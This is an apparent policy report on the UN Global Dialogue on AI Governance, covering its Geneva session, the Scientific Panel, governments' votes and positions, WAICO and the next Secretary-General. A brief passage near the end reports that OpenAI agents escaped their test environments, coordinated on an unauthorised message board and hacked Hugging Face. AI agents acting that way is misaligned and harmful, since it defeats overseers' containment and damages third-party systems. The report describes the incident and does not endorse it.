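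Smaller groups have taken up the subject in the meantime. G7 leaders discussed incident sharing in June 2026, and the United States and China later made a narrow deal on AI incidents. Officials in California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an incident. Most of the countries the Advisory Body wanted to include are not part of any of these arrangements.

The Dialogue does not cover military AI. Negotiators widened this exclusion over successive drafts. In the second revision of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact. The next draft excluded military AI from the resolution itself, and the July 2025 draft extended the exclusion to everything the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue do. The final text kept that wording.

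Civilian AI is hard to separate from military AI, because armies and hospitals can use the same chips and models. In his opening speech in Geneva, Guterres acknowledged that the Dialogue was about civilian AI, then called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

### How does the Scientific Panel fit in?

The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Guterres had to hold an open call for candidates and recommend 40, and the Assembly then appointed them for three years. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff were ineligible. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest and keep the disclosures up to date. The panel must have one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first two are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist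 from the Philippines.

The Panel publishes a yearly report, and shorter briefs when it thinks they are needed. It presents the report at the Dialogue, and its co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. But its work has to be "non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but can't recommend a law against it. Bengio told the delegates in Geneva that policy recommendations were their job, according to the UN's *Setting the Scene*, an unofficial transcript. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", saying it contained only what all 40 experts could accept.

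This arrangement protects the Panel from pressure to support particular policies, but governments have no duty to respond to its findings. The Panel found, for example, that AI models are less safe in languages with little machine-readable text. The Assembly didn't ask each government to report at the next session on what it had done about such findings, though it could have. Joris de Mooij suggests in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that the Co-Chairs use the Panel's work to guide their consultations and the structure of the next session. That would need almost no extra resources, but a government could still ignore any finding it disliked.

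### Who came to Geneva?

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The Co-Chairs counted more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). The EU's diplomatic service gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries (EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*). It may have counted registrations, which the UN's technology envoy put at more than 4,000 at the opening.

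The Dialogue did what its designers wanted at least on attendance, with 163 delegations coming to Geneva. Guterres told the meeting that 193 nations were taking this step together, but about 30 of them seem to have sent nobody. The turnout was still impressive, because only 75 countries had joined any of the AI initiatives that the Advisory Body counted in 2024. Even if all 75 came, more than 80 of the delegations must have been from countries that had joined none.

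The Co-Chairs had also consulted widely for six months and received over 1,500 written submissions. According to Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, more than half came from Asia and Africa, a share they find striking, and civil society sent more than any other group. The regional share is roughly in line with the two regions' share of UN membership, about 56%, though such a close match is unusual for an international process on AI.

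In the submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments' ranking may still reflect concern for safety, because a country with no staff to test AI systems may see training testers as the first step towards safety.

### What did governments and companies say?

After the Scientific Panel's presentation, participants discussed four themes: AI's opportunities and wider effects, the AI divide, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. Ministers and other participants then took part in a session titled "Dialogue of Dialogues".

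Guterres called for common safety baselines and testing methods for the most advanced systems. He also proposed a child safety pledge for AI companies. Companies that accept it would test any system that children can access, with independent oversight, and would prevent and report sexual images of children. Their systems would also have to connect a child in distress with a person who could help. The pledge is voluntary, so its value depends on which companies accept it and whether anyone checks that they comply.

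Governments differed most visibly over human rights. Three legal scholars compared the written statements in *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) and found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries. Japan, Türkiye and a group of countries promoting AI capacity-building did not mention human rights either. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI "grounded in international human rights law". Japan's omission shows that the division isn't simply between rich and poor countries.

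The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, stressed the need for independent science and warned against a race to the bottom. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who emphasised AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. This was low-level representation for a meeting with more than 60 ministers, but not the "absence" that Aneja and Gupta describe.

Companies attended too, but neither Tanner and colleagues nor the civil society groups that reported on the session describe what any of them said. Industry leaders also had other opportunities to speak with political leaders. In June, France invited the heads of several AI companies to a working lunch with G7 leaders. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed, a new AI for Good Global Commission held its first meeting in the same city. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, UN officials, executives from Nvidia,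 Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google, and James Manyika, who co-chaired the Advisory Body.

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the commission has no members from civil society or universities. It can't make rules either. But an executive with a seat beside presidents has little reason to wait for a turn to speak in a hall of 3,000 people. To influence how companies build AI, a dialogue will need to give senior executives a reason to attend and answer questions.

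Two smaller projects began during the session. One is a children's rights coalition of governments, UN agencies, technology companies and child welfare experts (Global Issues' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026)). The other is the UN AI Resource Hub, which the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* describes in the context of AI work scattered across many UN bodies. The coalition may prove more important because its members can act without waiting for 193 governments to agree.

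### What did the Co-Chairs conclude?

The Co-Chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published their summary on 8 September. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
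2. Wide gaps remain in computing, data, skills and institutions, so continued investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Everyone involved must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work together.

Very few governments would object to the four points, which contain no sums of money, deadlines or duties. "Sustained investment" could mean the $3 billion that Guterres wants for the Global Fund for AI, or no more than donors already spend.

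The third point is in some tension with the statements that left out human rights. Omitting them doesn't mean opposing them, though, and every government had accepted human rights as a subject when the Assembly adopted the resolution. A Co-Chairs' summary also doesn't need each government's approval, so it can describe a convergence that some governments would resist if they had to sign it. López and Tammsaar wrote that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which covers most of what governments would have to settle before they could act together.

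### Can a forum without decisions change anything?

Aneja and Gupta think the Dialogue falls short of what less powerful groups need. They argue that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of AI's harms, so another place to discuss them adds little. The UN has no authority to turn the discussion into obligations. They object that speakers treated wider access to AI as good in itself and seldom named the companies and governments responsible for particular harms. The discussion largely left out war and domestic surveillance. The resolution explains why war was left out, but it allowed discussion of surveillance by police or welfare agencies.

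Defenders of the dialogue argue that only the UN gives every country a chance to shape global rules, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI*. Tammsaar told the opening session that the aim was to understand differences better, not to eliminate them. Two weeks later, Tanner and colleagues organised a private meeting with experts. Some saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments of the global South to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract and the way forward unclear.

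As its critics say, the Dialogue can't force anyone to do anything, but at present no other global forum could either. Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of the ITU, said in Geneva that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate. Annalena Baerbock, then the president of the General Assembly, called agreement among all 193 members "almost impossible". The practical alternative to a weak dialogue is therefore probably a set of smaller agreements that most countries aren't part of.

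This doesn't prove that shared understanding leads to rules. Governments can understand one another and still want different things, as the United States and China often do. A better test is whether the talks change what anyone does. The meeting would be justified even without a treaty if, for example, five regulators who met in Geneva agreed to accept the same safety documents, or a ministry dropped a plan for automated welfare decisions after hearing how one failed elsewhere. Nobody appears to be recording such results.

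The format makes such exchanges difficult because short statements are a poor way to learn why another country's policy failed, and they leave little time for discussion. If each of the 163 delegations spoke for three minutes, their statements would take just over eight hours. Two days of UN meetings typically allow about 12 hours, so less than four would remain for the Scientific Panel, more than 1,000 other organisations and any discussion.

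#### Which voices were too weak?

Five civil society coalitions welcomed the first session as an important start, but reported that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented (Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026)). The coalitions also found few opportunities for governments to talk directly with other participants.

Among other practical remedies, they want the organisers to confirm speakers explicitly, announce changes to panels at least two weeks in advance and help participants from the global South get visas. A community organiser from rural Peru may need months to arrange a visa and a grant for the flight, so a late invitation can make it impossible to attend. People who can't travel, or who attend but don't get to speak, should also have another way to contribute.

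Better representation at the meeting would only partly solve the problem. In the next cycle, governments are supposed to agree on a text through consultations among themselves, while "taking into account" what others have contributed. Civil society could therefore get more speaking time in New York and still have little influence over the text. The Co-Chairs could reduce that risk by publishing drafts and explaining in writing why they rejected particular suggestions.

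### Plans for a more useful dialogue

New York University's Center on International Cooperation has produced the most detailed plan. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, published in January, proposed a Global AI Governance Roadmap. Governments would develop it over the first two sessions, as one document with six annexes:

| Annex | Main contents |
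|---|---|
| Evaluation of advanced models | Common tests, risk categories and disclosure thresholds |
| Information integrity | Expectations on authentic content, elections and online platforms |
| Access to AI | Regional hubs, shared compute, multilingual data and a voluntary fund or credit scheme |
| AI in public services | Minimum standards for purchasing, audits and human oversight |
| Compatibility of rules | Minimum documentation and templates for recognising other countries' checks |
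| Institutions | Options for coordinating the many bodies that work on AI |

A single package has the advantage of allowing bargaining. A government that mainly wants computing power could accept safety tests in return, and a donor worried about dangerous models could pay for access. The package could also reunite the three 2024 proposals, since the annex on access covers both data and a possible fund.

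But the roadmap is far too much for the time and money available. Camelli and de Mooij describe the Dialogue as an informal exchange without negotiation, yet most of these annexes would need negotiation. They also note that the UN provided no new money for the process from its regular budget. The four areas of convergence from Geneva don't include such a roadmap. The annex on public services looks the most achievable, because every government buys software and few would have to change their foreign policy to ask suppliers for better documents.

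De Mooij's September paper for the Center on International Cooperation, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), focuses on the months between sessions. He thinks the work done then will determine whether wide participation becomes political agreement, and he singles out child protection as a prominent theme in Geneva. Child protection is a sensible place to start because almost every government has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and so has already accepted many of the principles. Governments would still have to agree on details, such as what counts as a system that a child can reach.

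Aneja and Gupta prefer permanent regional forums with the money and authority to shape the agenda over time. They would also separate subjects that need more discussion from harms that researchers have already documented, and set clear expectations of companies and governments on those harms. The legal scholars at EJIL: Talk! think universal access to AI is the theme most likely to produce commitments, because it fits the UN's work on development. That may be true of written commitments, but the Global Fund for AI has no known pledges.

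Restoring the voluntary exchange of incidents would be cheaper than any of these plans. Governments could fill in a short form stating what kind of system was involved, what went wrong, how they found out and what stopped it. They could use the OECD's existing classification of AI incidents. The form would be of limited use until more countries require companies to report incidents, but it would show which governments are receiving such reports.

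### The next session

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026, the president of the General Assembly appointed the new Co-Chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies will take over coordination from ITU and UNESCO.

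Williams and Cha have a harder job than their predecessors, López and Tammsaar, who only had to summarise what people said. The new Co-Chairs must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. They also have less time, because they took office about six and a half months before their session, while López and Tammsaar had just over eight months.

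Money could again determine who takes part. The Assembly told the Secretariat to support the Dialogue from existing resources and encouraged donors to pay for delegates to travel from developing countries. Zambia complained in November that resources had not been secured, which suggests that these arrangements may not be enough. Paying for 100 delegates at an assumed $5,000 each would cost $500,000, which one government or foundation could easily afford.

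The common understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when governments can also decide whether the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel continue on their present terms. The Panel's members have three-year appointments, but the Assembly has arranged only one more session of the Dialogue. That session, in New York, is the last planned opportunity to show what the Dialogue can achieve before the review.

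## Who supports the UN's role in AI governance, and who opposes it?

Most governments have voted for a UN role in AI, and the United States is the main opponent. US opposition matters more than its single vote because American companies build many of the most advanced models and could pay for much of the fund. The supporters also disagree about the UN's purpose.

### How have governments voted?

| Date | Subject | Proposed by | Result in the General Assembly |
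|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe and trustworthy AI | United States | Adopted without a vote |
| July 2024 | AI capacity-building | China | Adopted without a vote |
| August 2025 | Creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | Spain and Costa Rica led the talks | Adopted without a vote |
| February 2026 | Appointing the Panel's 40 members | Secretary-General | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions |
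| November 2026 | The UN's role in AI for development | Russia | 79 for, 57 against, 47 abstentions (in committee) |

The Biden administration based the first resolution on voluntary safety commitments that the White House had obtained from Google, OpenAI and other companies, according to Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024). Mills (2026) reports in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* that this resolution had more than 120 co-sponsors and China's had more than 140. So only two years ago, both countries considered the UN a suitable place to discuss AI.

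In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Scientific Panel's members. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and said that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against them. Ukraine supports the Panel but abstained because it suspected the expert nominated by Russia of a conflict of interest. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. Another 72 countries did not vote.

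Many of the 57 countries that opposed the November draft had backed the Panel nine months earlier, and their complaints were about this particular text. Votes in favour did fall from 117 to 79, and *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) correctly describes the result as the UN's deepest split on AI by vote count. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, EconoTimes reports. Some governments may also have been reluctant to support a Russian text during the war in Ukraine, although none gave that as a reason.

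The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft's supporters wanted a digital future without a few states and corporations dictating to them, according to a Russian state media report (Алешин (2026), in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*). Mexico voted for the draft but asked governments to respect the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue.

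### Why does the United States object?

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the New Delhi summit in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He argued that AI rules have to be local because they should serve the needs of particular people. He complained of a "general atmosphere of fear" at forums such as the Global Dialogue, and argued that a focus on speculative risks protects dominant companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

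The point about dominant companies is plausible for binding rules, since a large company can afford more lawyers than a start-up, but it is much weaker against a forum that can't make rules. Kratsios seems to worry about where such a forum might lead. In September he told the Security Council, the UN body responsible for peace and security, that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. That worry has some basis, since UNCITRAL's model law on electronic commerce was also optional and has influenced legislation in 88 states.

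The Trump administration has become more consistent in its opposition over time. It let the August 2025 resolution pass without a vote, but CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* says the United States "was alone in pushing back" at the launch of the Dialogue a month later. The United States also voted against a 2025 resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024, arguing that it might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology" (Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that his country "rejects" attempts to regulate AI globally. But he has not ruled out all cooperation, as the United States' narrow deal with China on AI incidents shows.

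Kratsios's diagnosis of the AI divide is close to the UN's. He said that developing countries face two extra barriers, a lack of finance and of technical skill. His remedy is for American agencies and a new fund at the World Bank to help those countries import American AI. A "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers would help them use it.

The US offer may be better than the UN's for some countries, because the US agencies already exist and the UN fund has no known pledges. A government that wants a data centre could apply to the US development bank. Kratsios also promised to work with local data and languages and to avoid locking customers in. But a programme for financing American exports inevitably favours American suppliers, and it is a less obvious source of money for a clinic that wants to record its patients' language.

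### What does China want?

Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, told the Security Council in September that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. He warned against forming cliques that force others to take sides, and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony", as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports. He recommended open-source models, which many Chinese companies release. When the Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel, China's representative asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

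These positions suit China's interests. A government that downloads a Chinese model depends less on American companies, and China has many friends in the Assembly, where each country has one vote. Supporting the Dialogue also requires little of China, since it produces no binding rules and leaves out military AI. China's support may still be sincere, but a contribution to the fund or a Chinese company accepting outside safety tests would be better evidence of it.

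#### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Dialogue closed in Geneva, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Guterres attended. China proposed the organisation as a platform for coordinating policy and building capacity, particularly in the global South. Most of the signatories are low- or middle-income countries, according to Mills.

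The next day, at the opening of an AI conference in the same city, China promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years (China Economic Net's *New AI initiatives create 'window of opportunity' for developing countries* (2026)). That is 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight for each of about 130 developing countries. If China reserved the places for WAICO's members, each would get about 35 a year. Either way, the places would usefully add to other training but are far too few to give a country minimum AI capacity.

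WAICO's work overlaps with the Dialogue's on policy and with that of the UN's network of centres on training people. It overlaps less with the Global Fund for AI, unless China or other members give WAICO a large budget. WAICO's announced work does not include a framework for training data.

UN officials have avoided calling it a rival. Jason Slater of the UN Industrial Development Organization repeated Guterres's statement that "we will be partners" and added that the UN would "wait and see". China has also nominated a centre for the UN network, so it is taking part in both.

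WAICO hardly competes with the UN as a forum yet. Only 29 countries signed in Shanghai, while 163 delegations went to Geneva, although Mills writes that WAICO is attracting poorer countries faster than the UN can reach them. The two are more likely to compete for money and people. If asked to contribute to the UN fund, China could point to what it already spends through WAICO, and a ministry with four technology officials can't send them to every meeting. WAICO's members could also use it to agree on common positions before UN talks, as the G7 and the EU already do. How much China shapes those positions will depend on who pays for the organisation and how its members vote.

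### What do the EU, India and developing countries want?

The European Union supports the Panel and the Dialogue more clearly than any other large economic power. Denmark's representative, speaking for the EU in August 2025, welcomed the consensus on creating them as a sign that the UN remained relevant (United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The EU's priorities were an independent panel and a dialogue that included more than governments. Its AI Act already sets binding rules, so it doesn't need the UN to regulate companies in Europe. It has been less enthusiastic about new commitments on money and technology transfer, which many developing countries want most.

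Other Europeans want to go further on safety. In September, Finland and Norway led 22 countries in calling for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, and suggested an oversight body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Mills reports. The United States, China and Britain did not sign. Britain would rather work through the G20, which it will lead in 2027. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said he wanted a single set of global standards.

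India has put most of its effort into its own forum. By March 2026, 92 countries had signed the declaration from its New Delhi summit, according to a policy brief from the South Centre. The declaration promotes cheap access to AI, open-source tools and respect for national sovereignty, and the summit had the advantage of asking governments for very little. Indian officials also arranged several voluntary projects, including a charter on access to basic AI resources and a shared collection of tools for testing models, similar to one the Advisory Body wanted its fund to pay for. The summit also prominently featured the Panel and the Dialogue, so India seems to see its own work as a complement to the UN's.

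Uruguay's representative told the Assembly in February that the Group of 77 and China wants "comprehensive international frameworks" that give developing countries a fair part in shaping AI. The group supported the 2025 resolution, but Iraq, speaking for it at the time, warned others not to mistake the bloc's flexibility for a compromise on capacity-building and participation.

Ministers from developing countries demanded a greater say in AI governance in September 2026. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries can't be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing (Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026)). Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, asked who designs AI, who benefits,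 who bears the risks and who answers for the harm.

The fund would address the demand for a share of the technology, and the Dialogue the demand for a say in the decisions.

The bloc is also less united than its joint statements suggest. Paraguay voted against both the Panel's appointment and the Russian draft. Even if every vote for the Russian draft came from the bloc, at least 50 of its more than 130 members did not vote for it.

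### What do companies and civil society want?

In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Security Council for international rules. Amodei wanted common standards for testing models, ways to verify what they can do, and an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons. Altman called for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reports and secure channels for sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He also said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

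Altman's request resembles the incident sharing that governments left out of the Dialogue, so at least one large company would have a reason to support restoring it. But in the reported remarks, neither man asked for the global fund or for rules on the origin of training data, which would cost their companies money or expose their sources. Calling for regulation also commits the companies to little when the government best placed to impose it has refused. Both companies had released new models in the week after they first called for a slower pace.

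The Arms Control Association writes that leaders of commercial technology companies have described even mild international controls as a threat to the development of advanced AI.

Civil society organisations mostly want a stronger UN and a larger role for themselves in it. Hickok and colleagues, who work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, see the UN as a leading force for AI governance based on human rights. The center had proposed an international panel to the Advisory Body, so it is partly praising its own idea. Other groups are more critical, as the complaints about Geneva and the fund's reliance on large companies showed. Unlike the White House, which objects to the UN doing too much, nearly all of these groups want it to do more.

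### The case for the UN as the venue

Guterres argued in Shanghai in July that a few governments or firms should not run AI on their own, and that every country should have "a seat at the table" (Global Issues). Only the UN can offer that many seats, but a seat doesn't guarantee influence. A Kenyan delegate can speak in Geneva without affecting how OpenAI tests its next model. Researchers could study whether participation changes anything by comparing what poorer countries ask for with what later agreements contain. Wagner thinks those countries deserve a say even if the outcome stays the same, which is a value judgment.

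Supporters also argue that the UN's decisions are more legitimate than those of a small group of countries. Spain's representative told the Assembly that AI creates interdependence that no state can manage alone. Kratsios would reply that legitimate rules come from governments answering to their own people. Each is right about some problems. A country can decide for itself whether children should use chatbots at school, but a law on Australian developers couldn't have prevented an American company's agent from entering Australia's health database.

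The deeper disagreement is about what makes a decision fair, which more evidence won't settle. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu's 10,000 people have the same vote as India's 1.4 billion, and many of the governments voting did not win a free election. Someone can therefore accept that the UN represents states but doubt that it represents the world's people.

A more practical argument for the UN's role is that its agencies already work on development with the health and education ministries that would use much of the useful AI in poor countries. The South Centre considers the Global Digital Compact the most viable route to sharing AI's benefits. Critics can answer that development banks have far more money. Nobody has compared these routes for AI, so the dispute is mainly due to a lack of evidence.

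How much developing countries could gain from AI is also uncertain. Dunya News cites the World Bank as saying that AI could give them a century's worth of development in a decade if they fix their gaps in electricity, internet access and skills, a gain that would justify an enormous programme. It also cites an IMF estimate that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years, which would justify a modest one.

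### The case against it

The UN is probably too slow to respond to a new model, but not too slow to build training centres or agree on how ministries should buy software. Almost 22 months passed between the Advisory Body's report and the first Dialogue. If the size of the tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, it grew roughly 8 to 40 times in that period. But even the EU, with only 27 members and a parliament that could make binding law, needed about three years to pass its AI Act. The Assembly can also vote when consensus fails, as it did when the United States opposed the Panel.

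The UN also can't enforce anything through the Dialogue, though G7 statements and summit declarations are voluntary too. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them. Yoshua Bengio told the Council that no country could by itself contain the danger from AI acting outside human control (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026)). If he is right, enforcement will need both governments wherever the talks take place. Trump has called such fears a "hoax". Whether the danger is real is a question of fact, and the disagreement over it affects nearly every other argument here, because someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to accept any limits.

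Critics sometimes raise two opposite objections, either of which might prove true of the Dialogue, but not both at once. Kratsios, for example, described international efforts as either "purely symbolic" or a sacrifice of self-determination.

The objection that the UN lacks technical expertise is weaker than it was in 2024. In September 2026 the Scientific Panel published an account of how a swarm of OpenAI agents had left their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. That was quick for a UN body. But the Panel's mandate is to assess existing research, so it depends heavily on what companies and government laboratories disclose.

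Supporters and opponents of a UN role both point to duplication among AI forums, which is a real problem. The South Centre lists meetings of the G7, the G20, the BRICS group of emerging economies and a series of AI summits, with overlapping agendas and sometimes contradictory approaches. It concludes that the UN should connect them. An opponent could conclude from the same list that the world doesn't need another forum. Deciding which forum should give way means deciding whose priorities come first. Small countries would usually give up the UN last, because they may not have a seat in the others.

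The hardest objection to a UN role to answer is that very few countries build frontier AI. American and Chinese developers produced 94 of the 107 notable models that the Scientific Panel counted for 2025. A testing agreement between the two governments would therefore do more for frontier safety than a resolution supported by the other 191 UN members.

But this argument covers only one kind of problem. The US and China don't need to agree for Ghana and Peru to share a test for medical software, or for a fund to pay for speech data. The countries that build frontier models could sensibly negotiate limits on them while the UN works on access, public services and shared evidence. The drawback, which Wagner complained of, is that everybody else would have to live with safety standards written by two governments. The UN could reduce this problem by giving other countries a chance to question those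 standards, if the two governments agreed to present them.

### What could the next Secretary-General change?

Guterres has been the proposals' most persistent advocate. His successor takes over in January 2027. Four candidates to succeed him took part in the first public dialogues in April 2026: Michelle Bachelet, Rafael Grossi, Rebeca Grynspan and Macky Sall.

Bachelet, a former president of Chile, has the clearest record on AI. As the UN's human rights chief, she led work on a 2021 report that recommended banning "AI applications that cannot be operated in compliance with international human rights law", as Hickok and colleagues recount. The report also called for a moratorium on selling and using high-risk systems. Both measures go well beyond the Advisory Body's three proposals. Many civil society groups would welcome them, but they are hard to reconcile with the American position.

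The other candidates' careers are only limited evidence of their views. Grossi has run the International Atomic Energy Agency, so he knows what inspections require and how much they depend on governments letting inspectors in. Grynspan has led UNCTAD, which supports the working group on data governance and has proposed shared computing for poorer countries. Sall, a former president of Senegal, has governed one of the countries the fund is meant to help.

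The selection process gives all candidates for Secretary-General a reason to be careful about what they promise on AI. The Security Council has to recommend a candidate before the General Assembly can appoint anyone, and either the United States or China can veto the recommendation. A candidate who promised strong global rules for AI would risk an American veto, but most of the Assembly would be disappointed if a candidate promised to drop the subject.

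Once in office, the new Secretary-General will have more freedom to decide how hard to press for the fund, whom to put in charge of the UN's digital office and how much time to spend persuading donors. Washington might be more willing to tolerate the fund if the Secretary-General presents it as a way to train people and test software, with no regulatory role. The US would still be unlikely to contribute while the administration prefers to finance American exports, so the Secretary-General should probably start by approaching China and the governments that already support the UN's work on AI, such as the EU's members.
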